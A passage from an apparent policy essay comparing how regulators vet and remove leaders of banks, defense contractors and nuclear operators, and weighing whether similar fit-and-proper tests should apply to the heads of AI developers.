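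Regulators have a more important power over people already in their posts. It covers directors, officers, other employees and controlling shareholders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, explains in the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022) that it must prove three things:

1. Misconduct, such as breaking a law or a written agreement with the regulator, following an unsafe practice or breaching a duty to the bank.
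2. An effect, meaning that the bank lost money or probably will, that depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or that the person gained from the misconduct.
3. Culpability, meaning that the person was dishonest or showed willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The regulator has to show that each element is more likely true than not. Disregard means something close to recklessness, so a banker who made an honest mistake should keep the job even if the bank lost a lot of money.

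Under the U.S. Code, the regulator sends a notice that states the facts, and a hearing normally follows within 30 to 60 days. If the bank or its depositors need immediate protection, the regulator can suspend the person at once, who then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. Anyone who loses at the hearing can appeal to a federal court.

The ban covers all insured banks and credit unions, so the person can't move to a competitor. It also stops the person from voting for a bank's directors, so a banned majority shareholder can't elect a board that will bring them back. If Mark Zuckerberg were removed from Meta, he could elect such a board. The FDIC's manual describes banned major shareholders asking permission to vote at a single meeting.

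Regulators use this power regularly. *FDIC publishes enforcement actions from September 2025* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the FDIC banned five people that month. The FDIC listed five more for October, four of them from Truist Bank (FDIC, 2025), and one for the following February (FDIC, 2026). The lists don't give job titles, but the manual's advice on lower-level employees suggests that many of those banned never ran a bank.

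The best-known chief executive to receive a ban is John Stumpf of Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Public anger forced him to resign in 2016. In 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty from another regulator, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Because he had already left, the ban served mainly to keep him from returning and to warn others.

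### Clearing executives at defense contractors

An American company that needs access to classified information must first get a facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the person with ultimate authority over the facility, normally the chief executive, must hold a personal security clearance, as must the two officials in charge of security and of insider threats. The NRC's *Key personnel* has a similar rule for nuclear companies that handle classified material.

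Government investigators look into each person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record, drug and alcohol use, mental health and honesty, among other things. They once repeated the investigation every five or ten years, but they now check records continuously.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* lets other influential people, such as a director or majority owner, avoid a clearance if the company excludes them from classified information and the government agrees. The company's board must formally declare that the person doesn't need the information and can't harm the company's classified work. This is much harder to declare about a founder who makes the major decisions than about a passive investor.

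If a new chief executive doesn't yet have a clearance, the company can temporarily exclude them while a cleared employee takes over the security duties. If the government refuses the clearance, the company has to appoint someone else as senior management official or lose its eligibility. The government can start by barring the company from new classified contracts, and the agency that awarded the existing ones decides whether that work continues.

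A company may also be able to put the classified work in a subsidiary whose own chief executive has a clearance, because the government assesses parents and subsidiaries separately. An AI developer can sell to classified customers through a partner with its own clearances, as Anthropic did through Palantir and Amazon.

A company's leader can also have access to only some of its classified work. In December 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk had a top-secret clearance, but that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking access for him to its most sensitive programs because he would face questions about foreign contacts and drug use. Musk had said earlier that three years of random tests at NASA's request found no trace of drugs or alcohol. SpaceX kept winning classified contracts because other executives could oversee them.

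There appears to be no published count of companies that have lost eligibility because of a chief executive. The system is good at keeping secrets from people the government doesn't trust, but the government rarely has to use it to decide who runs a company.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons

Nuclear plants select people for checks by their access rather than their rank. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort, anyone who could affect the plant's safety electronically and the people who guard it. A control room operator always needs a check, but the chief executive of the company that owns the plant may not.

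The plant's operator checks each person's identity, credit record, criminal history and past three years of employment, and asks people outside the family how reliable the person is. A psychologist or psychiatrist also gives a standard written test, with thresholds fixed in advance. Anyone whose scores raise concern then gets an interview, as does everyone in the most critical jobs. Following the test with an interview reduces false alarms.

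The checks continue after the person starts work. Supervisors review each worker every year, and colleagues must report worrying behavior. Records checks come every five years, or every three for the most critical jobs, which also require a new psychological assessment every five years. Someone who fails can learn why and ask for an impartial review, but must stay out in the meantime. Other plants must also keep the person out unless he or she passes the whole process again.

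The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, has proposed reducing random drug testing for most plant employees and making the rules on access more flexible (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts later savings. The proposal is part of a wider effort by the Trump administration to build more reactors.

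The NRC can also consider the character of a license applicant, including its managers. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, hearings on the integrity and competence of the owner's management helped keep the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985. This is one of the few cases in which an American safety regulator withheld permission to operate partly because of doubts about the people in charge.

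Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program, a commander reviews a person's medical and personnel records, a background investigation and an interview before certifying them to work with nuclear weapons, and can withdraw the certification at any time. According to figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams, the program removed about 5,000 people a year in the late 1970s, or roughly 4 percent of those it covered. This is far stricter than any bank regulator's vetting, and the military can sustain it because it can give removed people other work and has trained replacements.

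The reliability program for nuclear launch officers still misses a great deal. In 2014 the Air Force found that about half of the launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. All of them had passed the reliability checks. The program is designed to identify people who are unstable or impaired, and it is much less useful for predicting what an otherwise ordinary group will do under pressure to get perfect scores.

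The US president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, needs neither certification nor a security clearance. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The Constitution allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to declare a president unable to serve, but nobody has used that procedure against a president's will.

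A principled reason for the exemption is that voters choose the president, and officials who could reject the winner on psychological grounds would have more power than the voters. The public doesn't choose the heads of AI developers, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

### What AI law requires of leaders

AI laws regulate models and companies, and none of the main ones lets a regulator reject or remove a leader.

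The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is the closest to the British system. Signatories agree to say who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company, including a board committee or similar body that oversees those risks and executives who manage them. But the code sets no standard of honesty or competence for those people, and the Commission doesn't approve their appointments.

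California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation. If a chief executive misled California about a model's dangers, the company could therefore face a fine too small to affect it much, while a banker who misled the FCA in a comparable way could lose their career.

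New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and larger fines for repeated violations. It creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already runs background checks on the leaders of banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies, but the Act doesn't extend those checks to AI developers.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to government testing. It too concerns models rather than people, and no prominent bill from 2026 appears to add a test for leaders.

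The strongest existing American power comes from securities law, which lets a court ban someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a listed company. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked for such a ban when it sued Musk over his 2018 tweets about Tesla, but the settlement let him remain chief executive. Because the power is meant to protect investors, it would be easier to use against an AI leader who lied about revenue than against one who lied about safety.

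### The case for vetting the leaders of AI developers

The main argument for vetting the leaders of AI developers is the same as in banking. Shareholders don't bear the full cost of a bank failure, so they may tolerate a more reckless chief executive than the public would want. Shareholders in an AI developer may do the same, because they wouldn't bear the full cost of a serious accident caused by its system.

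Regulators can also act against leaders whose own boards can't make a dismissal last, such as Zuckerberg and probably Musk. A law modeled on the bank rules could suspend a controlling founder's voting rights as well as their role. Regulators can demand documents and question former employees, including those who signed agreements not to criticize the company.

The three-part bank test would need only small changes to apply to AI developers. Misconduct could mean breaking a safety law or a commitment to a regulator, the effect could be a serious risk to the public, and culpability could stay the same. A chief executive who told a regulator that the company had completed a safety test when it hadn't would meet all three conditions if the model was dangerous. One who broke no rules and openly released a risky model after a proper review would meet at most the second. The test would cover dishonesty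 and recklessness but not poor judgment, which may be the greater danger.

That gap is a reason to review decisions as well as people, and outside review would be useful even with a leader everyone trusted. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) asked if anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or bioweapon. Marcus is a persistent critic of Altman, who has defended his honesty under oath. Marcus called for outside review of Altman's decisions rather than a test of his fitness.

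### The objections

The most serious objection is that governments would use vetting against companies they dislike. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, after he opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, and called the process flawed.

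In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former federal cybersecurity chief who had called the 2020 election secure, and suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his former office. Krebs rejected the accusation and left SentinelOne within days.

In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan replied that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards. He kept his job after meeting Trump, and the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel later that month. The administration also moved against Anthropic after it refused the Defense Department's terms, and Trump's support helped Jensen Huang return to Nvidia, so political favor can help or hurt companies and their leaders.

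Some forms of vetting are much easier to abuse than others. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that courts should generally not second-guess the government's reasons for denying a security clearance, so an executive who lost one for political reasons would have little recourse. A bank regulator, by contrast, has to state facts, prove them at a hearing and defend them in court, though even that process puts a chief executive under enormous pressure to settle. A president can also threaten a chief executive without any vetting law, as Tan's case shows, so refusing to pass one wouldn't remove the danger.

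Vetting only new appointments would also leave out the founders who now run the leading companies. When Britain changed its system for approving bankers in 2016, it let most of those who already had approval keep their posts without applying again. If AI law did the same, the vetting might not be seriously tested until a founder left. Otherwise, officials would have to decide whether to remove some of the most prominent people in the industry all at once, probably with little evidence that would stand up in court.

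Even then, a fit-and-proper test might not rule anyone out. Britain's three criteria mostly screen out people with a record of dishonesty, incompetence or financial trouble. The heads of the leading developers are rich and have built successful companies, and courts have not resolved most of the allegations against them. Judging them on personality instead would produce too many false alarms. There is also no agreed standard of competence for leading a company that may build systems more capable than people.

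Some people the PRA consulted worried that a demanding test would lead companies to nominate candidates like their existing managers, who would be likely to pass, although the PRA said it didn't want that. Such nominations would tighten the filter, in Gautam Mukunda's sense, and could screen out someone unusual enough to slow down when competitors don't.

The last objection is that a country would only handicap itself by vetting its AI leaders. No American regulator could remove the chief executives of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. A banned founder might also start another company abroad and take staff along.

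The strength of this objection depends on how much leaders matter. If a competent successor would do about as well, removing a dishonest chief executive would set the country back little in the race. If the founder is irreplaceable, the loss would be larger, but so would the damage that a dishonest or reckless founder could do. Regulators ban American bankers even though American banks compete with foreign banks whose leaders the FDIC can't remove.
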